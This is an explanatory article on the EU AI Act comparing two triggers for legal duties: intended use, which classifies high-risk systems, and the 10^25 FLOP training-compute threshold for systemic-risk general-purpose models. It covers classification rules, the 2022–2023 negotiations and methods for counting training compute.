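# Training compute or intended use: two triggers for legal obligations on AI

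## What are the two triggers, and what does each one switch on?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations begin to apply in stages up to August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets transparency rules for content such as synthetic images, and imposes few or no duties on most AI products. Its heaviest continuing obligations apply to AI systems classified as high-risk and general-purpose AI models classified as posing systemic risk.

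A trigger is a fact about a model, product or company that makes a legal obligation apply. For the first group, the trigger is what the maker intends the system to be used for. For the second, it is usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

Two products show the difference between the triggers. One is a small program that ranks job applicants. A software firm trains it on tens of thousands of old applications, perhaps in three hours on a laptop, and sells it to personnel departments. The other is a frontier chat model, one of the most capable of its day, which a large AI company trains for weeks or months in data centres and sells for general use. Customers use it to write letters, translate, program and look things up.

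The Act applies to the ranking program because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and the program's small size makes no difference. The chat model has no comparable listed purpose. The Act applies to it because of its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it.

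### Models, systems, providers and deployers

One regime applies to models and the other to systems. A model is a large set of numbers, learned in training and arranged in a fixed structure, that turns an input into an output. A system is a model plus what people need to use it, which Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, lists as hardware, software and a user interface in its *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*. The ranking program is a system with a small model inside. The chat service through which most people use the frontier model is also a system.

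The Act's rules on models apply only to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream products. The model inside the ranking program does only one thing, so it does not meet this definition.

A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system in a professional capacity. The firm that sells the ranking program is its provider, and each employer that runs it is a deployer. Someone who asks the chat service for a recipe at home is neither. A company that adapts another company's general-purpose model does not automatically take on a model provider's duties, as the European Commission's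 *General FAQ* explains.

The intended purpose of a system is also a defined term. It covers the specific context and conditions of use, as shown in the provider's instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. Article 6 classes AI systems as high-risk based on their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and Annex I lists laws on regulated products such as medical devices.

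### What 10^25 operations amounts to

Training a model means adjusting its numbers many times, and each adjustment takes multiplications and additions. One such calculation, on numbers in the computer's usual format for fractions, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is easily confused with operations per second, a measure of speed, because that is commonly abbreviated as FLOPS.

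The AI Act's compute threshold is a total of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of how quickly they are performed. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days. Training the ranking program for three hours on a laptop running at 10^11 operations a second takes about 10^15 operations, or one ten-billionth of the threshold.

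According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, unless the provider shows otherwise. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure, and the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

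A third route into the heavier duties is designation by the Commission, which requires neither a listed use nor crossing the compute line. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria.

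"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate categories rather than two grades on one scale. The first concerns what a system does to people in a given setting, such as when a ranking program wrongly puts an applicant last. The second concerns large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others of equivalent impact, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal analysis, compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that engineers could fit into many machines, civilian or military. Like the engine, the model may be dangerous before anyone knows how it will be used.

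### The two regimes side by side

| | High-risk AI system | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | A system in a particular use | A general-purpose model, whatever others later build on it |
| Deciding fact | Intended purpose: a use in Annex III, or a safety role in a product under Annex I | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute (presumption), or designation under Annex XIII |
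| Who classifies | The provider, subject to checks by the authorities | The provider notifies the Commission; the Commission can also designate |
| When | Before the system goes on the market or into service | When the provider knows that the model meets or will meet the condition, possibly during training; for designation, when the Commission decides |
| Duties that follow | Articles 8 to 27: risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, security, and duties for deployers | Article 53, for every general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Article 55, for systemic-risk models only: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security |
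| Who bears them | Mainly the provider; also deployers, importers and distributors | The provider |
| Who enforces them | National market surveillance authorities; in some cases the Commission's AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Enforcement starts | When the duties apply | 2 August 2026 |

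Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the ranking program itself. Its maker, the provider, must identify and reduce the ways it could harm applicants, train and test it on data of suitable quality, write technical documentation, make the program keep logs, give employers usable instructions, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Articles 16 to 27 assign duties across the supply chain. The provider must run a quality management system and show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the requirements. For an applicant ranker, the provider carries out that assessment itself, because outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III category, biometric systems. Employers must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversight. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

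The chat model's provider has different duties. Under Article 53, it must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties apply to general-purpose models regardless of the compute threshold. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses systemic risk.

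The threshold triggers the obligations in Article 55. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups them under four headings: evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; monitoring and reporting serious incidents; and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. These obligations do not apply to businesses that only use the model.

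Both lists of duties can apply to one product. If the software firm builds its ranking program on the frontier model instead of its own small model, the AI company still has the duties of a model provider, and the software firm has those of a high-risk system's provider. The two must also specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the software firm needs to comply.

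Enforcement divides along similar lines, with one large exception. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The AI Office also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. That rule comes from the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, which also gives the office supervision of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. If the AI company sold an applicant ranker built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company, but an unrelated employer using the ranker would still be supervised by its national authority.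 National authorities still supervise some same-company systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

Both regimes cap fines at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For large companies, the cap is the higher of the two.

### The dates, and the postponement of 2026

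The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for systems in Annex I products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the EU postponed them because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the old date risked significantly increasing the cost of compliance.

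The postponement did not change the rules on general-purpose models, which had applied since 2 August 2025. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation does not suspend or defer obligations that already applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement of these rules at 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers had to comply, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers against them.

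The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act's obligations on model providers. Its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office says these powers are for cases where its technical discussions with providers are not enough. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice for meeting their duties.

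In October 2026, the frontier model's provider already has evaluation and reporting duties that the Commission can enforce. The maker of the applicant ranker has fourteen months before the high-risk duties begin, but data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to the tool.

Some rankers will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully marketed before then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a firm that sold its first copy in November 2027 could go on selling an unchanged program in 2028. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 instead get a fixed grace period and come under the rules on 2 August 2027,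 according to a European Commission Q&A page.

### Why the choice of trigger matters

Lawmakers want to regulate products that could do serious harm, but nobody can observe that potential directly. Laws therefore use a trigger, a fact that is easier to establish, which can cover products that pose little danger and miss some that are dangerous.

Either trigger can impose obligations on harmless products. A carefully tested program that ranks applicants fairly has the same listed use as one that was built carelessly, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can turn out to be unremarkable. In both cases, the provider pays for testing, paperwork and legal advice, and risks a fine for not complying, with little gain in safety.

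A trigger can also miss dangerous products. A system may hurt people in a use that no annex lists, and a model trained with less compute may be good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The provider of a general-purpose model below the compute threshold still has the documentation duties of Article 53. But Article 55 does not require the provider to test for systemic risks or report serious incidents unless evaluation places the model among the most advanced or the Commission designates it.

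## How does classification by intended use work, and why did general-purpose models not fit it?

Intended use is the older of the AI Act's two triggers. The European Commission based its April 2021 proposal on it. Negotiators added the compute threshold in December 2023, at the end of talks that had nearly failed over models with no particular intended use.

### From ethics guidelines to product-safety law

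The idea that rules on AI should depend on how it is used goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 52 experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018. In April 2019 the group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary code with seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The experts expected developers to apply these requirements according to context. They noted that a system that recommends songs raises different concerns from one that proposes critical medical treatment.

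In its February 2020 White Paper *On Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission turned this idea into a test for binding law. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and if the particular use was also likely to cause them. Hospital appointment-scheduling software would meet the sector condition but normally not the use condition. As an exception, the Commission proposed to treat recruitment as high-risk in every sector, because of its importance to individuals and because EU law already protects equality in employment.

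The 2021 proposal replaced this test with a list of uses and a link to existing product law, from which it also took the term "intended purpose". Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a device's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in sales material. The same program can therefore be a medical device or an ordinary fitness app, depending on what its maker claims for it. In product-safety law, the manufacturer generally decides what the product is for, checks it against the requirements for that use and puts it on sale, and the authorities inspect afterwards. Several of the expert group's seven requirements became legal duties within this structure, including data governance (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15).

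### How Article 6 classifies a system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are its most detailed account of how it reads Article 6. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026. The legal deadline had been 2 February, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) in the newsletter datalawgy. The Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

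A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Article 6(1) applies only if the system is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official standards. The European Commission considers that this choice does not change the system's classification.

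A safety component is a part that prevents or limits harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of household heating. Software that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill. The classification therefore depends on the consequences of failure as well as the provider's intention.

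The amending law of July 2026 narrowed this definition after the Commission had written its draft. According to a legal update on Mondaq (2026), functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer make a system high-risk automatically, as long as their failure creates no risk to health or safety. The gas appliance would probably still be covered. The same law moved machinery into the part of Annex I for products whose AI requirements are set through sector-specific rules, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add those requirements to the machinery rules.

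Most of the debate about intended use concerns the other route, Annex III. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. The list includes systems that rate the creditworthiness of private individuals, for example, but not systems that assess companies from their balance sheets. The provider has to classify its system before selling it. Promising that a human will make the final decision does not change the classification, because the European Commission reasons that human involvement does not alter what the system is for.

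Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that do have a listed use. A provider can rely on it if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as a text that someone has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading is an example.
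- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who decides on benefits.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

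The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the exemption as a concrete risk assessment, in which the four conditions indicate that a system poses no significant risk. The Commission, however, treats the conditions as exhaustive and sees no room for a separate assessment of how much risk remains. Under the Commission's reading, a firm whose ranking program has passed every fairness test still cannot use those results to leave the high-risk class. It has to show that the program does one of the four minor tasks, and ranking is not among them.

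Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the list by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed, so adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce overall protection, and it must review the list every year. Comparing these risks is difficult. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it in any Commission document from the 2021 impact assessment to the 2025 guidelines.

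### A recruiter's assistant built on a general-purpose model

Recruitment belongs to the employment area of Annex III. The European Commission discusses twenty examples of recruitment tools in its draft, and some that look technically similar fall into different classes.

| What the tool does | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compares applicants with a job description and shows the recruiter the "top 5" | High-risk | Its ranking is a main input to the decision |
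| Scores applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and affects who gets an interview |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It confirms a fact and assesses nothing else |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
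| Helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use | The candidate controls it, outside the selection process |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use | It does not recruit or select anyone |

Suppose a software firm builds an assistant for recruiters on a frontier chat model. It reads CVs, drafts job descriptions, arranges interviews and gives the recruiter a shortlist of five applicants.

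On its own, the interview scheduler would be exempt. The job-description writer would be too, as long as a human recruiter had already defined the tasks and qualifications. If the assistant worked out which qualifications the job needs, that function would be high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. The shortlist is clearly high-risk. It also involves profiling, since the assistant evaluates people's suitability from their personal data, so the exemption in Article 6(3) cannot apply.

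The Commission assesses such a product as a whole. If several components together influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, and a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. The software firm could still sell the scheduler as a separate product without the high-risk duties, if the scheduler were separable and did not feed into the selection.

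The software firm is the assistant's provider, each employer that uses it is a deployer, and the AI company has only a model provider's duties. Under Article 25, a distributor, employer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and thereby makes it high-risk.

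The rule on changed purposes matters most for general-purpose products. An employer might take an office chatbot, whose maker has consistently excluded recruitment in its terms and sales material, and set it up to rank applicants. The employer has then changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes a provider. It must carry out the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment that a specialist firm would otherwise have done. Under Article 25(2), the original maker normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the employer would have little help in meeting a provider's duties.

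The outcome is different if the maker advertises the same chatbot for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission would then consider those uses part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service excluding them would not prevent this if the marketing encouraged them. The chatbot would be high-risk from the start, and its maker would be the provider and the employer only a deployer. An employer's obligations can therefore be very different for the same use of the same software, depending on how the maker describes it.

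It is less clear what happens when a recruiter pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best three, because someone would have to decide whether this use "modifies" the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three situations arises.

In the original example, the software firm depends on the AI company for information about the model. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to give companies that want to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content. It includes:

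- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of systems it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected and prepared them

This is useful for engineers, but it leaves the software firm much of the work. The minimum list does not include test results showing whether the model ranks equally qualified men and women differently. The firm has to test that on its own product, with applicants and vacancies like those its customers will have. If it needs more from the AI company, it must rely on the written agreement that the Act requires between the two. With an exempt open-source model, the firm may not even get the Annex XII documentation.

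### What speaks for this trigger, and how predictable it is

The main argument for classification by use is that harm depends on context. The draft's recruitment examples include a tool that helps a candidate adapt a CV and one that ranks CVs for an employer. Both compare a person's history with a job description, and a firm could build both on the same model. The candidate can ignore a poor suggestion, but a mistake in the employer's ranking can exclude people who never learn why. The European Commission's general overview of the Act adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

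Classifying by intended use also lets lawmakers fit the duties to a system's purpose and possible harm, neither of which training compute measures. Employers hold far more information than applicants do, and hiring decisions affect people's livelihoods, so it makes sense to require suitable data, records and competent human oversight. Those duties would be excessive for a program that recommends music. The purpose can even determine whether a system is banned. The Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons, usually as high-risk systems. Gasiola and colleagues see this as a balance between the possible harm to people's rights and the reason for using the system.

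A trigger must also be predictable, because a provider must know before launch whether the duties apply. The best-known evidence is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), in which appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 AI systems used in companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. One system might have been banned. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

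The appliedAI team based those figures on drafts of the law, before lawmakers had agreed on the final exemptions in Article 6(3) and the Commission had published any examples. Some of the cases it found unclear would be easy to classify today. For example, a firm that sells interview-scheduling software can look up the answer in the 2026 draft.

Other cases still need judgement. The Commission's draft chapter on Annex III runs to more than 140 pages, and many of its distinctions depend on whether a system "materially" influences a decision. The chapter treats a job advertisement as a listed use if it is targeted at people by age or professional background, but not if it is placed according to the content of a web page. A targeted advertisement may also fall outside the listed uses if the employer selects the audience only by objective requirements inherent in the job. The draft calls the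 tool that organises CVs a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, an error that the final version may correct.

Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that the categories are too fixed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who considers the risk classes predefined and inflexible, with providers largely certifying themselves. Both complaints can be right, because the list of uses is rigid while the exemptions within it are flexible enough to create doubt. A harmful use outside the list brings no high-risk duties until someone amends the list. The provider of an obvious ranking tool can easily predict its legal position. The uncertainty mostly concerns tools that assist a decision without quite making it, including many products built on language models.

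### Why a model without a set purpose broke the scheme

The 2021 proposal had no good way to classify a general-purpose model, because customers choose how to use it. If only the uses named by the provider counted, a developer that named none would have no high-risk duties. Those duties would fall on the firms that built products with the model, which were often much smaller and could not inspect its training data or fix its faults. If every possible use counted, every general-purpose model would be high-risk. Its developer would have to manage the risks of recruitment, border control, exam marking and dozens of other uses without knowing who would use the model or on whom. Advocates of classification by use value it because duties can be fitted to the context, but the developer of a general-purpose model did not yet know the context.

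Misuse posed a separate problem. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so misuse cannot by itself give a system a listed purpose. No provider intends its model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and none of the eight areas in Annex III covers such help. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse in their risk management, but this duty does not apply to models outside the high-risk class. Addressing these dangers in law therefore required a trigger based on the model itself.

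### The negotiations of 2022 and 2023

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to agree on the final law. According to the Parliament's research service, the chapter on general-purpose models was one of the changes they made to the Commission's proposal. They took about two years to settle it.

In November 2021, the Council's Slovenian presidency suggested that general-purpose systems should not come under the Act merely by being on the market, and that the rules should apply once someone gave them a purpose that the Act covered. France, which held the presidency next, changed this approach. The common position that governments adopted on 6 December 2022 extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others could use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to decide later how to adapt those requirements. A provider could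 avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Commission's 2026 draft still uses a similar test for general-purpose systems.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. Within months, millions of people were using a product that did not clearly fit any category in the original proposal, and Parliament went considerably further than the Council had.

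In its position of 14 June 2023, Parliament created a separate set of duties for foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to control the quality of their data, test the model, document it for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. These duties did not depend on intended use, size or capability, so a small university spin-off could have had the same obligations as OpenAI.

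During the final negotiations in autumn 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council looked for a compromise with heavier duties for the most capable models. This met Parliament's wish for binding rules and spared smaller developers, but negotiators had to say which models were the most capable.

France, Germany and Italy objected to the whole approach in a joint paper that Reuters reported on 18 November 2023. They argued that the risks lay in the application of AI, not in the technology itself. They opposed untested binding rules for foundation models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. France and Germany both had young companies developing foundation models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

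The objection partly defended the original design, on the grounds that if harm depends on context, the law should regulate the company that puts a model into that context. This argument works best for harms like unfair recruitment, where a second company stands between the model and the person affected and can address the problem. It works less well when someone misuses the model directly, or when a fault in one model spreads to thousands of products whose makers cannot correct it. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law with no binding duties on the developers of these models.

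The two sides reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It divided general-purpose models into the two tiers now found in Articles 53 and 55, with 10^25 FLOP of training compute as the presumed dividing line. It partly met the three governments' preference for codes by including a code of practice that providers can use to show they meet binding duties. The deal kept classification by intended use for systems.

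The published reasons for choosing 10^25 are brief. Recital 111 of the Act explains why lawmakers used training compute, describing it as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities according to the state of the art at the time, but it gives no calculation for the number. Under the recital, the Commission should adjust this "initial threshold" as technology and industry change, and supplement it with benchmarks.

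In questions and answers published after the deal, the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It said that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough and that these models could pose systemic risks, so it was reasonable to place additional obligations on their providers. Negotiators also had a recent precedent in a United States executive order of 30 October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

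On the Commission's account, the 10^25 FLOP threshold separated the one or two leading models of late 2023 from all the others. It did not come from tests showing that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

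## How is a model's training compute counted against the 10^25 threshold?

Article 51 of the AI Act states the threshold but does not explain how providers should calculate their models' training compute. The method comes mostly from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but which the Commission bases its enforcement on. Outside experts had also studied the question for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), proposes counting rules that differ from the Commission's on several points.

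### From the presumption to the Commission's answer

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is to specify those tools in delegated acts. The article's only figure is in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission and, if it disputes the classification, argue its case.

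The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the notification procedure. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Providers can usually predict this because they reserve chips and money for a large training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking compute during training and afterwards. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider calculated it.

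Outsiders cannot easily establish when a company knows it will cross the threshold, and Erben and colleagues give two timings. In discussing the problem, they say developers would typically be certain about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. In their recommendation, the first notification comes when the company settles its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training. A notification made within the two-week limit could arrive as late as a week after training had begun if the limit ran from the first point, but would arrive at least a week before training if it ran from the second. Either way, the model would not yet exist, and the researchers concede that information this early may be of little use for assessing risk. They propose a more detailed submission when training ends and another when the model is final, whereas Article 52 requires only one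 notification.

Article 52(2) lets the provider argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. One way is to try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of those results. The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which should make the argument easier at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 8 × 10^25.

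Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission rules out basing this argument on safeguards because, in its view, they reduce a risk that the model still has. Safeguards therefore count towards the duties in Article 55 but do not remove the model from the systemic-risk class.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and under Article 52(3) the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. The provider can respond to a draft of the rejection, but its Article 55 duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. A provider that fails to notify risks a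 fine, and its duties count from the moment the model met the condition.

### Is crossing the line enough?

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. A company could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it to a few hundred customers for a harmless purpose. Lawyers can disagree about whether the threshold alone puts that model in the systemic-risk class or whether a risk meeting this definition must also exist.

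The wording of Article 51 favours the first answer. A model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets either of the article's two conditions, and the first condition mentions only capabilities. Article 52(2) supports the second answer, because it lets a provider avoid this classification by showing that its model presents no systemic risks even though it meets the capability condition. This suggests that capability and systemic risk are different things.

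Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a compute figure is not enough. They point out that Article 3(65) concerns market-wide effects and the spread of harm, while in practice the Act identifies models mainly by training compute. The Act may therefore cover compute-heavy models that society hardly relies on and miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. In finance, where the concept comes from, researchers look for systemic risk in how institutions interact, and Hacker and colleagues think a definition based on single models contradicts decades of that research. They also criticize Article 3(65) itself, because large-scale manipulation or discrimination need not come from the most advanced models.

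This is a fair criticism of the law, but it does not show that the current text makes systemic risk a separate condition for classification. The European Commission holds that the duties begin once the model meets the capability condition and that the provider must prove the absence of systemic risk, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission's reading fits the two articles better, because the exception in Article 52(2), which leaves the proof to the provider, would have little purpose if the Commission had to establish a systemic risk first. Under this reading, the definition still matters, but only after the provider has notified the Commission.

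### Counting from the chips and counting from the model

A provider can estimate its training compute from the hardware it used:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and the average share of that peak the chips achieved (utilisation). In one worked example from the Commission's annex, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

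Utilisation is the least certain term. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Peak speed depends on the number format, since halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the provider has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

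The other method starts from the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the learned numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words it processes. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Calculating how to change each parameter then takes about four more per parameter.

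Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The model passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training, but Meta could have calculated the total before training started.

The hardware formula gives plausible durations for the same run. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, for which the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have taken 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation they would have taken 68 days, and at the ends of the typical range, 60% and 20%, they would have taken 45 and 135 days. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates would have to guess the utilisation,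 and a guess that was off by a factor of two would make the total wrong by the same factor.

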